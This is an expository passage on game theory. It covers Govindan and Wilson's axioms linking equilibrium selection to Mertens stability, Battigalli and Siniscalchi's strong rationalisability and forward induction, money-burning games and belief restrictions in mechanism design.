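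### The theorem for two players

In 2012, Govindan and Wilson made three assumptions about solutions, which are again closed and connected sets of Nash equilibria:

1. Every equilibrium in a solution uses only undominated strategies.
2. Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium.
3. If a larger game embeds the original game, the solutions of the original game are exactly the translations of the larger game's solutions.

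Govindan and Wilson proved that in a two-player game with generic payoffs, each solution is an essential component of the set of undominated equilibria, and therefore a Mertens-stable set. "Essential" here refers to robustness to trembles, not to all changes in payoffs.

According to Govindan and Wilson (2025), the second and third assumptions imply that every solution contains a stable set. In generic two-player games, a stable set is a whole component of the perfect equilibria of the normal form, which are the same as the undominated equilibria. So a connected solution that contains a stable set and uses only undominated strategies cannot be larger than the stable set.

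The theorem does not select a single outcome in the game that van Damme used to argue for a stronger form of forward induction. In that game, (U, L) is Mertens-stable, and so are two sets of equilibria in which Player I chooses T and gets 2. Other equilibria with T connect these two sets, but in those II mixes L and R. This is dominated, because C gives her 2 against both U and D, while an equal mixture of L and R gives her 1.5. The undominated equilibria with T are therefore just the two stable sets. Small changes in the payoffs do not affect this pattern. The axioms allow all three sets as solutions and give no reason to prefer (U, L) to T.

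### Why three players are harder

With more than two players, embedding and quasi-perfect equilibrium do not imply stability. Govindan and Wilson show this with the beer-and-quiche game of Cho and Kreps, which has the same structure as the game about the weak and strong incumbents. In that game, the outcome in which both types signal "weak" is not stable.

If we treat the weak and the strong incumbent as two players instead of one player who plans for both cases, a redundant strategy of either can affect only that incumbent's own signal. Nothing then determines how common one incumbent's mistakes are relative to the other's. If the entrant sees an unexpected signal "strong", it may fight, believing that the signal probably comes from the weak incumbent. This deters the strong incumbent from sending it, so the bad outcome survives. Yet only one of the two incumbents is ever in business, so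 it is hard to see why treating them as two players should matter.

The 2025 paper therefore widens invariance again to cover adding dominated strategies and adding outsiders who have strategies they never use in equilibrium.

### Adding dominated strategies

Kohlberg and Mertens considered requiring that adding a dominated strategy not change the solutions, but rejected this because it conflicts with admissibility. The game with rows T, M and B from the section on backward induction shows the conflict. If we start with T alone, adding M makes (T, L) the only admissible equilibrium, while adding B makes (T, R) the only one. If neither addition may change the solutions, they cannot always be admissible.

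Govindan and Wilson propose either giving up admissibility or keeping it and allowing only additions that leave the players' beliefs comparable.

Axiom D requires a game to have the same solutions after weakly irrelevant strategies are added. Added strategies are *weakly irrelevant* if they are all weakly dominated, payoffs are unchanged when every player uses an original strategy, and the larger game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

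Keeping the Nash equilibria unchanged would not be enough without dominance. In an example from the paper, two players can each, in turn, take an outside option before a simultaneous game, and the possible outcomes are (3, 6) and (4, 3). Deleting dominated strategies step by step leaves (3, 6). Giving the first player one more move does not change the possible outcomes, but the deletions now leave (4, 3). The larger game has some additional equilibria, so the example is suggestive but does not prove the point.

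Axiom D*, which follows the second answer, covers fewer additions. Weakly irrelevant strategies are *strongly irrelevant* if there is also a translation *f* of the larger game's profiles into profiles of the original game. It must leave the original profiles unchanged and be linear in each player's probabilities. Write *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff in the original game and *v*ᵢ for that player's payoff in the larger one. For every profile *r* in which the added strategies have small enough probabilities, and for any two original strategies *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ, the translation must satisfy

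*v*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) exactly when *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *f*₋ᵢ(*r*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *f*₋ᵢ(*r*)).

Axiom D* requires a game to have the same solutions before and after we add strongly irrelevant strategies. Any belief a player could form about small mistakes in the larger game corresponds to a belief in the original game that leads to the same ranking of the player's original strategies.

The example from Kohlberg and Mertens shows the difference. Suppose the added row is:

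| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **New** | 1, *a* | 1, *b* |

The new row is weakly irrelevant for any *a* and *b*, because Player I never plays it. If *a* equals *b*, Player II is indifferent between L and R with or without the new row, so we can translate the new row into T, and the row is strongly irrelevant. If *a* is larger than *b*, Player II strictly prefers L whenever Player I might play the new row by mistake, but in the original game she is indifferent whatever she believes, so the new row has no translation. Axiom D* therefore does not apply to the additions that worried Kohlberg and Mertens.

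Mertens had already argued for the simplest case. If we add a copy of a strategy and subtract a positive constant from its owner's payoff whenever the copy is played, the copy is strictly dominated, but the other players' payoffs are the same as under the original. He thought that adding such a copy should not change the solutions.

### Adding outsiders with unused strategies

Axiom I* extends embedding in a similar way. A larger game *strongly embeds* the original game if it satisfies three conditions:

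1. Some of the outsiders' strategies are such that, whatever the insiders do, every equilibrium among the outsiders uses only those strategies.
2. As long as the outsiders use only those strategies, each insider can still produce every mixed strategy of the original game.
3. There is a translation that preserves each insider's ranking of strategies, even when the outsiders use their other strategies with small probability.

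Axiom I* requires the solutions of the original game to be exactly the translations of the solutions of any game that strongly embeds it. Strong embedding allows the outsiders' unused strategies to interfere with the insiders, for example by replacing an insider's choice, because this never happens in equilibrium.

In the paper's example, two outsiders O₁ and O₂ play this game, in which O₁ chooses the row:

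| | *l* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

O₂ moves only if O₁ has not played Top, and can't tell Middle from Bottom. If O₂ plays *l* with probability *q*, O₁ gets 3*q* from Middle and 3(1 − *q*) from Bottom. In every equilibrium, O₁ plays Top and *q* lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Since O₂ mixes, O₂ must be indifferent between *l* and *r* in a sequential equilibrium. O₂ gets 2 from *l* if O₁ played Bottom and 1 from *r* if O₁ played Middle, so O₂ must believe that O₁ is twice as likely to have played Middle by mistake as Bottom.

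We now connect this game to the incumbents. A fair coin replaces the strong incumbent's signal if O₁ plays Middle, and the weak incumbent's signal if O₁ plays Bottom. Since O₁ always plays Top in equilibrium, this is a strong embedding, so by Axiom I* the incumbents and the entrant have the same solutions as before.

### How the axioms reject the bad outcome

Govindan and Wilson's argument for beer and quiche also works, with small changes, for the incumbents. The weak incumbent gets an extra strategy X, which signals "weak" or "strong" according to a fair coin, lowers his payoff by an additional 0.1, and replaces O₁'s choice with Bottom. Tossing the coin himself strictly dominates X, and to everyone else X looks the same as Bottom, so X is strongly irrelevant. By Axiom D*, adding X does not change the solutions.

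In another tree, the weak incumbent first decides whether to signal "weak" and, if not, chooses between X and signalling "strong". Suppose this tree has a sequential equilibrium in which both incumbents signal "weak". The entrant then does not fight after "weak". Let *s* be the probability that the entrant fights after "strong".

1. Signalling "strong" gives the weak incumbent −1 − 2*s*. X gives him half of that, minus 0.1, which is better by at least 0.4. So if he does not signal "weak", he uses X, and he signals "strong" directly infinitely more rarely.
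2. O₂ must believe that Middle is twice as likely as Bottom, counting the cases in which X causes Bottom. A coin toss therefore replaces the strong incumbent's signal twice as often as the weak one's.
3. The incumbent is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9. When the entrant sees "strong", the odds that it comes from the weak incumbent are therefore at most 0.1 × 1 to 0.9 × 2, which is a probability of about 5%. The strong incumbent's own mistakes can only lower this figure. So the entrant does not fight.
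4. The strong incumbent then gets 0 from signalling "strong" and −1 from signalling "weak", so he switches.

The tree therefore has no sequential or quasi-perfect equilibrium with the bad outcome, so no solution can consist of equilibria that lead to it. The argument needs X because the weak incumbent might otherwise signal "strong" by mistake far more often than the outsiders interfere, and it needs the outsiders to connect the weak incumbent's mistakes with the strong one's.

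In this game, a different dominated strategy can be enough on its own. Suppose X uses a coin flip to choose the signal for whichever incumbent is in business. An unexpected signal "strong" that comes from X is then nine times as likely to come from the strong incumbent as from the weak one. X is again strongly irrelevant, because the translation may depend on the whole profile. But this works only because one incumbent's choice doesn't affect the other's payoff. In trees where players move one after another, outsiders are necessary.

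A strategy that lets one player replace another's signal is harder to accept as irrelevant than a coin toss. It can still be defended as irrelevant because Axiom D* compares only individual decision problems. As long as the weak incumbent is unlikely to use X, every player ranks the original strategies as they would in the original game, given the translated beliefs. Someone who accepts that only these rankings matter has no reason to object to how the new strategy works.

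### The theorem for any number of players

Axiom B requires that, for every game tree with the game's normal form, each solution contains an equilibrium equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of that tree. Govindan and Wilson prove that Mertens stability satisfies Axioms B, D* and I*. They also prove that, in a generic game tree, every solution of any other concept that satisfies these axioms contains a Mertens-stable set. With generic payoffs, all equilibria in a connected solution have the same outcome, so every solution leads to a stable outcome.

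This conclusion is weaker than the 2012 one because a solution may be larger than the stable set it contains. For example, a concept that always selects whole essential components satisfies all three axioms, even though these components can include dominated strategies. The extra equilibria differ from those in the stable set only in what players would do after moves that nobody expects.

Adding admissibility to the axioms does not restore the stronger result, because with three or more players an undominated equilibrium need not be perfect. Govindan and Wilson call the further requirement that solutions be as small as possible "devoid of any decision-theoretic meaning". They think it more promising to describe an equilibrium by its lexicographic beliefs, which include what players would think after unexpected moves, and to require connectedness for these richer objects. This raises technical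 questions, such as whether to allow infinitely many levels of belief.

The theorem also does not select among stable outcomes. In the coordination game with payoffs of 10 and 1, both pure equilibria and the mixed equilibrium are stable. A solution concept can satisfy the axioms and return all three.

### Stability against essential components

Axioms D and I are stronger versions of D* and I*. Axiom D covers all weakly irrelevant strategies. Axiom I covers *weak embeddings*, in which the translation must preserve the insiders' rankings only when the outsiders play their equilibrium strategies. Under Axioms B, D and I, each solution of a generic game tree is an essential component, once we merge duplicate strategies.

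Under the stronger axioms, more games count as equivalent. In the incumbent game, a weak embedding could give the entrant a payoff of 5 for fighting when a coin has replaced the strong incumbent's signal. If the entrant sees an unexpected signal "strong" and attributes it to the coin, it will fight, although fighting a strong incumbent is a bad move in the original game. Axiom I still requires the solutions to stay the same, because the outsiders never cause the coin to replace the signal in equilibrium.

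Payoffs that apply only after mistakes can therefore be arbitrary, so these axioms lead to robustness against all changes in payoffs. When Pahl and Pimienta removed an outside option by letting chance put the players into an altered game with tiny probability, chance played a role similar to that of the outsiders here.

In van Damme's game, the predicted outcome depends on the choice of axioms. The component in which Player I takes 2 (T) has index 0, so Axioms D and I allow only the solution (U, L), while the weaker D* and I* also allow T. Axioms D and I thus support van Damme's view that Player I should go in, but for a different reason, since they do not refer to what Player I's move reveals.

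Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because Axiom D conflicts with admissibility. They also object that Axioms D and I make games equivalent even when the beliefs in one cannot be matched with the beliefs in the other, although arguments for or against an outcome often depend on those beliefs. They still expect the parallel theorem to interest those who value robustness to payoff changes. They suggest that further axioms might select the stable sets that lie inside essential components.

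The axioms also help to compare other concepts. Francesc Dilmé calls an outcome *sequentially stable* if, for all small trembles and payoff changes, some approximately perfect equilibrium has a nearby outcome. Every stable outcome is sequentially stable, but the converse is false. In Pahl and Pimienta's variant of the outside-option game, the outside option is sequentially stable if the first player decides in two steps, but not if the player makes the same decision in one step, so the concept violates invariance. Klaus Ritzberger and colleagues defined *solid outcomes*, which form a subset of the essential ones, and proved that every set of solid outcomes contains the outcome of a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The concept therefore satisfies Axiom B. A preliminary analysis by Govindan and Wilson suggests that it also satisfies Axioms D and I.

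### How the axioms produce a topological property

None of the axioms requires a solution to survive small changes to the game. Trembles appear only in the definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium, which needs just one sequence of them. Yet the theorem leads to Mertens stability, whose definition uses algebraic topology.

Suppose a continuous rule assigns a tremble to each pair of a tremble and a nearby equilibrium. As the section on stable sets explains, the rule must assign at least one pair the tremble it already has. Finding such a pair is a fixed-point problem. Finding a backward induction equilibrium in a solution is one such problem, and Axiom B requires every solution to contain one. The invariance axioms extend this requirement to the corresponding problem in every larger game. Govindan and Wilson prove that these larger games produce enough fixed-point problems that the solution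 must contain a stable set.

The proof supposes that a solution of a generic tree contains no stable set, and then constructs a larger game in which the solution fails:

1. Since the solution contains no stable set, there is a continuous rule that never assigns a pair near the solution the tremble it already has.
2. Several outsiders join the game. One has payoffs that make it optimal to choose the tremble that the rule prescribes. Another gets 1 for copying that choice and 0 otherwise. Others have payoffs that make it optimal to report accurately how likely the insiders' moves are relative to one another.
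3. A further group of outsiders can interfere with the insiders, as O₁ did with the incumbents. When they do, the insider plays the strategy given by the copied tremble.
4. Each insider gets dominated strategies that look to the others like such interference. An insider who would otherwise make a clearly bad move by mistake prefers one of these strategies, so such mistakes become much rarer than interference.
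5. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium that translates into the solution, the insiders' mistakes must therefore follow the copied tremble, which is the one that the rule prescribes. The rule has assigned a pair the tremble it already has, which contradicts step 1.

So the larger game has no quasi-perfect equilibrium that translates into the solution. By Axioms D* and I*, a concept that selects this solution in the original game must select a corresponding solution in the larger game, which violates Axiom B.

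The proof uses another small game among outsiders to make the interference in step 3 affect every insider equally often. With *N* insiders there are *N* senders, each of whom can stay silent and get *N*, or send a message. A receiver who sees a message guesses which sender it came from, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. A sender who sends a message gets 0 if the receiver names them and *N* + 1 if the receiver names someone else. Each sender therefore stays silent only if the receiver would name them with probability at least 1/(*N* + 1). This means the receiver must be willing to name any of the senders, and so must consider them equally likely to have sent the message.

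A finite game cannot reproduce a continuous rule exactly. The proof therefore divides the space of trembles and beliefs into small cells and approximates the rule closely enough that the approximation still never returns the tremble it started from.

### Testing the premises

Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to use sequential equilibrium, but their proof needs quasi-perfect equilibrium. If the axiom used Selten's perfect equilibrium instead, stability would fail it. In Mertens's voting game, every perfect equilibrium of the game tree uses a dominated strategy, so a stable set would contain none of them. Essential components would satisfy the revised axiom, and the theorem about them would still hold.

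Requiring solutions to be connected lets the theory choose between outcomes, but the requirement does not correspond to any principle of rational choice. Govindan and Wilson's objection to minimal solutions therefore has some force against connected ones too. For essential components, the same theorem holds if we require solutions to be minimal instead of connected. The requirement that solutions be closed matters less, because the results about outcomes do not depend on it.

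None of the axioms B, D* and I* follows from the other two. For example, the rule that selects each perfect equilibrium of the normal form as a solution satisfies D* and I* but not B. In the four-move game, Player II can stop at her first opportunity with probability 2/3 in a perfect equilibrium, but she stops there for certain in a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

Govindan and Wilson construct artificial solution concepts to show that each of the other two axioms is needed. One selects the stable sets in every game except a small outside-option game and the games formed by adding strongly irrelevant strategies to it, where it also accepts the outside option. This concept satisfies B and D* but violates I*. Another makes a similar exception for the three-player beer-and-quiche game and violates only D*. It is still an open question whether a milder version of D* or I* would be enough.

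The theorem's conclusion applies only to game trees with generic payoffs, but the theorem requires the axioms to hold in all finite games, including those constructed in the proof. Someone who finds the axioms reasonable only for generic games therefore cannot use this proof.

The proof needs generic payoffs because one can then describe the equilibria near a solution by a set with the same dimension as the space of trembles. In that case, Mertens's condition holds exactly when every continuous rule assigns some pair its own tremble. With payoff ties, the set of equilibria can have more dimensions than the space of trembles. Mertens's condition is then stricter, so failing it no longer guarantees a rule that the proof can turn into a game.

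Govindan and Wilson have also studied *metastability*, which uses the fixed-point property directly and drops the requirement about dimension. Metastable sets coincide with stable sets in generic game trees and share many of their properties. But Axiom I* implies the small worlds property and the decomposition axiom for unrelated games, and metastable sets satisfy only weaker forms of both. Govindan and Wilson suggest that metastability together with I* might imply stability, which would give some hope of extending the theorem to all games. They also leave open the possibility that the right concept for all games is weaker than stability and stronger than metastability.

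## Rationalisability in game trees

Every solution discussed so far consists of Nash equilibria, so it assumes that the players anticipate one another correctly. The forward induction argument for (M, L) in the outside-option game assumes only that Player I would not choose B, that Player II can work this out, and that Player I can predict what II will conclude. Theories of rationalisability describe what follows from this kind of reasoning without assuming equilibrium.

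### Best replies to reasonable beliefs

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently introduced rationalisability. A strategy is *rationalisable* if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players that gives positive probability only to their rationalisable strategies. The rationalisable strategies are those left after repeatedly deleting every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining strategies. With two players, this is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. With more players, the two procedures can differ if each player must believe that the others choose independently.

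In matching pennies, rationalisability excludes no strategy. Suppose Player I wins if the coins match. He may play heads because he expects heads from II. She would play heads if she expected tails from him. He would play tails if he expected tails from her, and she would play tails if she expected heads from him, which is where the chain of reasoning began. All four outcomes are therefore possible, and in each of them one player has guessed wrong without reasoning badly. In the only Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

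The same can happen in a game whose only equilibrium is in pure strategies. This is Bernheim's example:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ | *b*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| ***a*₄** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

An equal mixture of *b*₁ and *b*₃ always gives Player II more than *b*₄, so we can eliminate *b*₄. Player I then gets 0 from *a*₄ against every remaining strategy, so we can eliminate *a*₄ too. All the other strategies are rationalisable. For example, Player I can play *a*₁ expecting *b*₃, which II would play expecting *a*₃, which I would play expecting *b*₁, which II would play expecting *a*₁. The equilibrium (*a*₂, *b*₂) gives each player 3. If the players instead try to outguess each other using only *a*₁, *a*₃, *b*₁ and *b*₃, and are equally good at it, they can expect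 3.5 each.

Bernheim derived rationalisability from the premises that players treat the choices of others as uncertain events and that everyone satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty. He also assumed that the second premise is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A person who satisfies Savage's axioms maximises expected utility given their own probabilities, so each player must choose a best reply to some belief. Since each player knows this about the others, the belief can include only strategies that are best replies to some belief, and each further level of knowledge adds one more round of deletion. Conversely, some chain of beliefs justifies any strategy that survives, as in the circle above, so rationality alone cannot exclude it.

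According to *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Tan and Werlang (1984) and Bernheim (1985) formally proved the equivalence between rationalisability and common knowledge of rationality. Bernheim's 1986 axiomatic treatment compared rationalisability with other solution concepts by the assumptions each one needs. Later authors usually speak of common *belief* in rationality rather than common knowledge, since a player can be certain of something false. Nash equilibrium requires more than common belief in rationality. If each of two rational players is certain of the strategy the other plays, their strategies form an equilibrium, but Savage's axioms do not ensure that the players' expectations are correct.

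### Beliefs that change during the game

In the table of the entry game, the store's empty threat to fight is rationalisable, because Out and Fight are best replies to each other. Rejecting the threat requires considering what the store would do after seeing the entrant come in.

In a tree, each player therefore has a *system of conditional beliefs*, which consists of a belief about the other players' strategies at the start and another at each of the player's information sets. At an information set *h*, the player must give probability 1 to strategies of the others that allow play to reach *h*. The player must also follow the rules of conditional probability wherever they apply. If *h*′ comes after *h*, and *E* is a set of strategies that allow play to reach *h*′, then

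μ(*E* | *h*) = μ(*E* | *h*′) · μ(*h*′ | *h*),

where μ(*h*′ | *h*) is the probability, according to the player's belief at *h*, that the others' strategies allow play to reach *h*′. If this probability is zero, reaching *h*′ is a surprise, and the formula leaves the new belief open. A strategy is a *sequential best reply* to the system if it is optimal, given these beliefs, at every information set that it does not itself exclude.

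Pearce introduced in 1984 what is now called *strong rationalisability* and in older papers extensive-form rationalisability. It limits what a player may believe after a surprise. The procedure starts with all strategies and deletes some in each round. A strategy survives round *n* if it is a sequential best reply to a system of conditional beliefs that meets a condition for every earlier round. If strategies of the others that survived that earlier round can explain how play reached an information set, the player must be certain there that the others are using such strategies.

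A player assumes that an unexpected move came from the most sophisticated reasoning consistent with it. In the entry game, round 1 deletes Fight because acquiescing is better for the incumbent once the entrant enters, and round 2 deletes Out.

Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, proved that Pearce's definition is equivalent to one that is easier to interpret. Critics such as Philip Reny and Kaushik Basu had objected that the concept seems to assume common knowledge of rationality even at points that no rational player would reach. In Battigalli's version, the players start with a shared hierarchy of hypotheses and, when surprised, give up only the hypotheses that the surprise contradicts. He concedes that this leaves no room for a player who feigns irrationality to mislead the other.

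### The outside-option game, round by round

Three rounds of deletion solve the outside-option game with *x* = 0:

| Round | Player I's strategies left | Player II's strategies left | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, M | L, R | B gives Player I at most 1, and T gives him 2 |
| 2 | T, M | L | Only M can explain why II has to move, and L is her best reply to M |
| 3 | M | L | Against L, M gives Player I 3, and T gives him 2 |

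R survives round 1 because Player II may still believe that Player I has chosen B, but in round 2 she can no longer believe this. She can be certain at the start that Player I will choose T, but if he goes in, she has to attribute the move to M, the only remaining strategy that explains it. The result is the equilibrium (M, L), although no step assumes that the players expect an equilibrium or have correct beliefs.

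The result depends on what Player II believes if Player I unexpectedly goes in. Suppose the players are certain of each other's rationality only at the start, and may believe anything once something unexpected happens. Player II can then be certain that Player I will choose T and, if he goes in, conclude that he has chosen B. She therefore plans R, and Player I, expecting this, chooses T. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, use a game of the same kind to show that initial common certainty of rationality is too weak to produce forward induction.

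### Strong belief

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's remedy is a condition they call *strong belief*. A player strongly believes a hypothesis if the player is certain of it at the start and remains certain of it at every information set that is consistent with it. They then assume that:

1. every player is rational;
2. every player strongly believes that the others are rational;
3. every player strongly believes that the others satisfy both of these conditions;
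4. and so on, with each new hypothesis including all the earlier ones.

Together, these assumptions are called *rationality and common strong belief in rationality*. To express them formally, Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a *type structure*, which gives each player a set of possible types. Each type has a system of conditional beliefs about the other players' strategies and types, and therefore has beliefs about what the others will do, what they believe, and so on. The structure is *complete* if every possible system of such beliefs belongs to some type, so that the model rules out no belief in advance.

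Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in any complete type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality are exactly the strongly rationalisable ones. Rationality alone corresponds to round 1, strong belief in rationality adds round 2, and each further assumption adds another round. The theorem spells out how players must revise their beliefs for strong rationalisability to apply, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi leave users to judge whether that is plausible in a particular case.

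Someone who is certain of a hypothesis is ordinarily also certain of everything it implies, but a player can strongly believe a hypothesis without strongly believing everything it implies. In the outside-option game, the hypothesis "Player I is rational and is certain that II will play R" implies that Player I is rational. It also implies that he chooses T, so going in refutes it. Player II can therefore strongly believe this hypothesis and still decide, if I goes in, that he is irrational and has chosen B. She then does not strongly believe that he is rational.

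### Agreement with backward induction

In games with perfect information, each player who moves knows everything that has happened. Battigalli says that such a game has *no relevant ties* if a player whose choice can decide between two end points always gets different payoffs from them. He proved that strong rationalisability then leads to the same outcome as backward induction.

The four-move game that Govindan and Wilson used, in which the players take turns to stop or pass, has no relevant ties. Round 1 deletes the plan of always passing for both players, because each loses by passing at their last opportunity. Player II may still pass once, since she can believe that Player I will pass twice. In round 2, if Player I passes first, she must believe that Player I plans to stop at the next opportunity, so she stops at her first move. In round 3, Player I also stops at the first move.

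*Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (Perea, 2018) gives a new proof of Battigalli's theorem. Perea showed that the order in which one deletes strategies under forward induction reasoning does not affect the outcomes, and that working back from the ends of the tree is one possible order.

The strategies can still differ. In a game of Reny's, the two players again alternate. The payoffs for stopping at each successive move are (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and they are (4, 0) if nobody stops. By backward induction, both players stop at every opportunity. But if Player I passes and then stops, he gets at most 2, less than the 3 he gets by stopping at once. Passing makes sense for him only if he hopes to get 4, so II concludes that he will pass again. She therefore passes as well, planning to stop at the last move and get 3 instead of the 2 she could take now.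 Player I foresees this and stops at once. The outcome agrees with backward induction, but II plans to pass at her first move, where she would stop under backward induction.

This game also shows why each hypothesis in the list must include the earlier ones. A rational Player I passes only if he thinks II might pass at the last move, which a rational II would never do. After a pass, II therefore cannot believe both that I is rational and that he is certain of her rationality. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's assumptions require her to keep the first belief and drop the second.

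Strong rationalisability gives the same outcomes as backward induction, including the less intuitive ones. It predicts that the chain store in Selten's game acquiesces to entry in every town, and that players never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, assume instead that players avoid weakly dominated strategies and that this is common knowledge. Their procedure deletes all such strategies for all players at once in each round. They prove that, for finite trees with perfect recall, the procedure gives the same result on the tree as on its table. Reasoning about what others could rationally do therefore need not depend on how one draws the game, even without assuming equilibrium.

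### Burning money

Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel showed in 1992 how far forward induction can go when a player has the option of destroying some of their own payoff. Suppose two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. (U, L) gives Player I 4 and Player II 1, (D, R) gives them 1 and 4, and any other pair gives both 0. Before they choose simultaneously, Player I can burn 2 units of his payoff while II watches. If he does, the payoffs become:

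| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, 4 |

Strong rationalisability solves the game in five rounds:

1. Burning and then playing D gives Player I at most −1, while playing D without burning gives him at least 0. Player I therefore never burns and then plays D.
2. If Player I burns, II concludes that he will play U, and she plays L.
3. Player I can now count on 2 from burning and playing U. Playing D without burning gives him at most 1, so he no longer considers it.
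4. If Player I does *not* burn, II again concludes that he will play U, and she plays L.
5. Player I does not burn, and gets 4.

Having the option to burn money gives Player I his favourite outcome without his burning any. Subgame perfection also allows the outcome in which he does not burn and the players choose (D, R). The same five rounds work for any amount between 0.2 and 3. If the amount is smaller, burning and then playing D can be a best reply, and if it is larger, burning no longer guarantees Player I more than he could get from D.

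The argument is fragile because each step relies on the one before. If Player II doubted Player I's rationality after seeing him burn money, the second step would fail, and so would her inference when he does not burn it. However, the argument does not depend much on exact payoffs. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, obtains a unique outcome in money-burning games even if the players know only how the others rank the outcomes, not their attitudes to risk.

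### Conventions and other shared beliefs

A complete type structure suits players who have no reason to expect one kind of behaviour over another, but real players may have such a reason, such as a shared history or custom. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, studied how the predictions change when all players take some restriction on beliefs for granted.

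In the main example, Bob can stay out or play a coordination game with Ann, in which each prefers a different way of coordinating. Staying out is better for Bob than coordinating Ann's way but worse than coordinating his own way. Without restrictions, if Bob comes in, Ann infers that he is aiming for his own way and goes along with it, so he does come in.

Now suppose their society has a "lady's choice" convention, so everyone takes it for granted that Ann will try for the outcome she likes best. Bob then stays out. If he came in anyway, Ann could not see this as a rational move by someone who believes in the convention, so she could believe anything about what he will do next. Both players satisfy every level of common strong belief in rationality, but the prediction changes from Bob coming in to Bob staying out.

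The convention excludes some beliefs but allows an outcome that the unrestricted analysis rules out. When the players can hold fewer beliefs, fewer moves have a rational explanation, so strong belief in rationality constrains the players at fewer information sets.

Battigalli and Friedenberg also characterised every prediction that such restrictions can produce. Take a set of strategies for each of two players. The two sets form an *extensive-form best response set* if, for each strategy in either set, there is a system of conditional beliefs such that:

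- the strategy is a sequential best reply to these beliefs;
- the beliefs include strong belief that the other player uses a strategy in the other set;
- every other sequential best reply to the same beliefs also belongs to the player's set.

For any type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality form such a pair of sets, though the sets may be empty. Conversely, every non-empty such pair comes from some type structure. An analyst who does not know which conventions the players share should therefore consider all of these pairs.

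In two-player games with perfect information and no relevant ties, each pair leads to the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but not always the backward induction outcome. In one of Battigalli and Friedenberg's examples, two players who alternate get 3 each if they both keep going and 2 each if Ann stops at once. Backward induction predicts that they keep going. But if everyone takes it for granted that Bob would stop at his turn, Ann stops at once. If she kept going, Bob would have to conclude that she was irrational. He might then expect her to stop at her next move, which would make stopping his best reply. In other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, the conventions make no difference, because every non-empty pair has both players defecting throughout.

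### Restrictions that only sharpen the prediction

Some restrictions on players' beliefs cannot introduce new outcomes. Catonini (2020), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, showed this for restrictions that express belief in a particular probability distribution over the end points of the tree. Battigalli and Catonini (2026), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*, proved a similar result for games in which players have private information (their *payoff types*). If the restrictions concern only the players' initial beliefs about one another's payoff types, at least one path of play is possible with the restrictions, and every such path is also possible without them.

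What players would do away from these paths can still change. In Battigalli and Catonini's example, a sender of type *x*, *y* or *z* chooses Left or Right, and a receiver who does not know the type responds. With the sender's payoff first, the payoffs are:

| Type | Left, *a* | Left, *b* | Right, *c* | Right, *d* | Right, *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***x*** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
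| ***y*** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| ***z*** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without restrictions, type *x* never chooses Right, which gives it 0. The receiver therefore does not respond to Right with *e*, which is good only against *x*. Type *y* would choose Right only if it expected *e*, so it chooses Left. The receiver then attributes Right to *z* and responds with *c*, so *z* chooses Left as well. Every type chooses Left, and the receiver may respond with *a* or *b*.

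Now suppose everyone takes it for granted that the receiver is initially certain of facing type *z*. A receiver who expects *z* to choose Left will respond to Left with *a*, and one who thinks *z* might choose Right will respond to Right with *c*. Either response is enough to make Left better for *z*, so *z* now drops Right before *y* does. The receiver then attributes Right to *y*, and the planned response to Right changes from *c* to *d*. Every type still chooses Left, and the receiver responds with *a*, one of the two responses possible before.

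The theorem does not extend to restrictions on how others will behave, such as the lady's choice convention. It also fails for restrictions on what players believe about types after the game has started.

Battigalli and Catonini use the theorem to settle an open question about *mechanisms*, the rules a planner sets so that rational participants reach a desired result. Suppose three people compete for one item, and each person's value for it is their own private signal plus two thirds of the sum of the others' signals. If the participants act simultaneously and the planner does not know what they believe about each other, the planner can achieve only results that ignore the signals. Müller showed in 2016 that planners can achieve many more results if participants move in sequence and use forward induction. In the three-person example, a sequential mechanism can give the item to someone with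 a high signal and collect 90% of its expected value to that person. The theorem implies that such mechanisms still work whatever the participants initially believe about one another's information, because these beliefs can only remove possible paths of play.

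## What the axioms do and do not settle between equilibrium and rationalisability

Govindan and Wilson's theorems select among Nash equilibria but do not show that rational players will play one. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* defines a solution as a closed, connected set of Nash equilibria before it states any axiom. The axioms therefore give no reason to believe that players will predict each other correctly.

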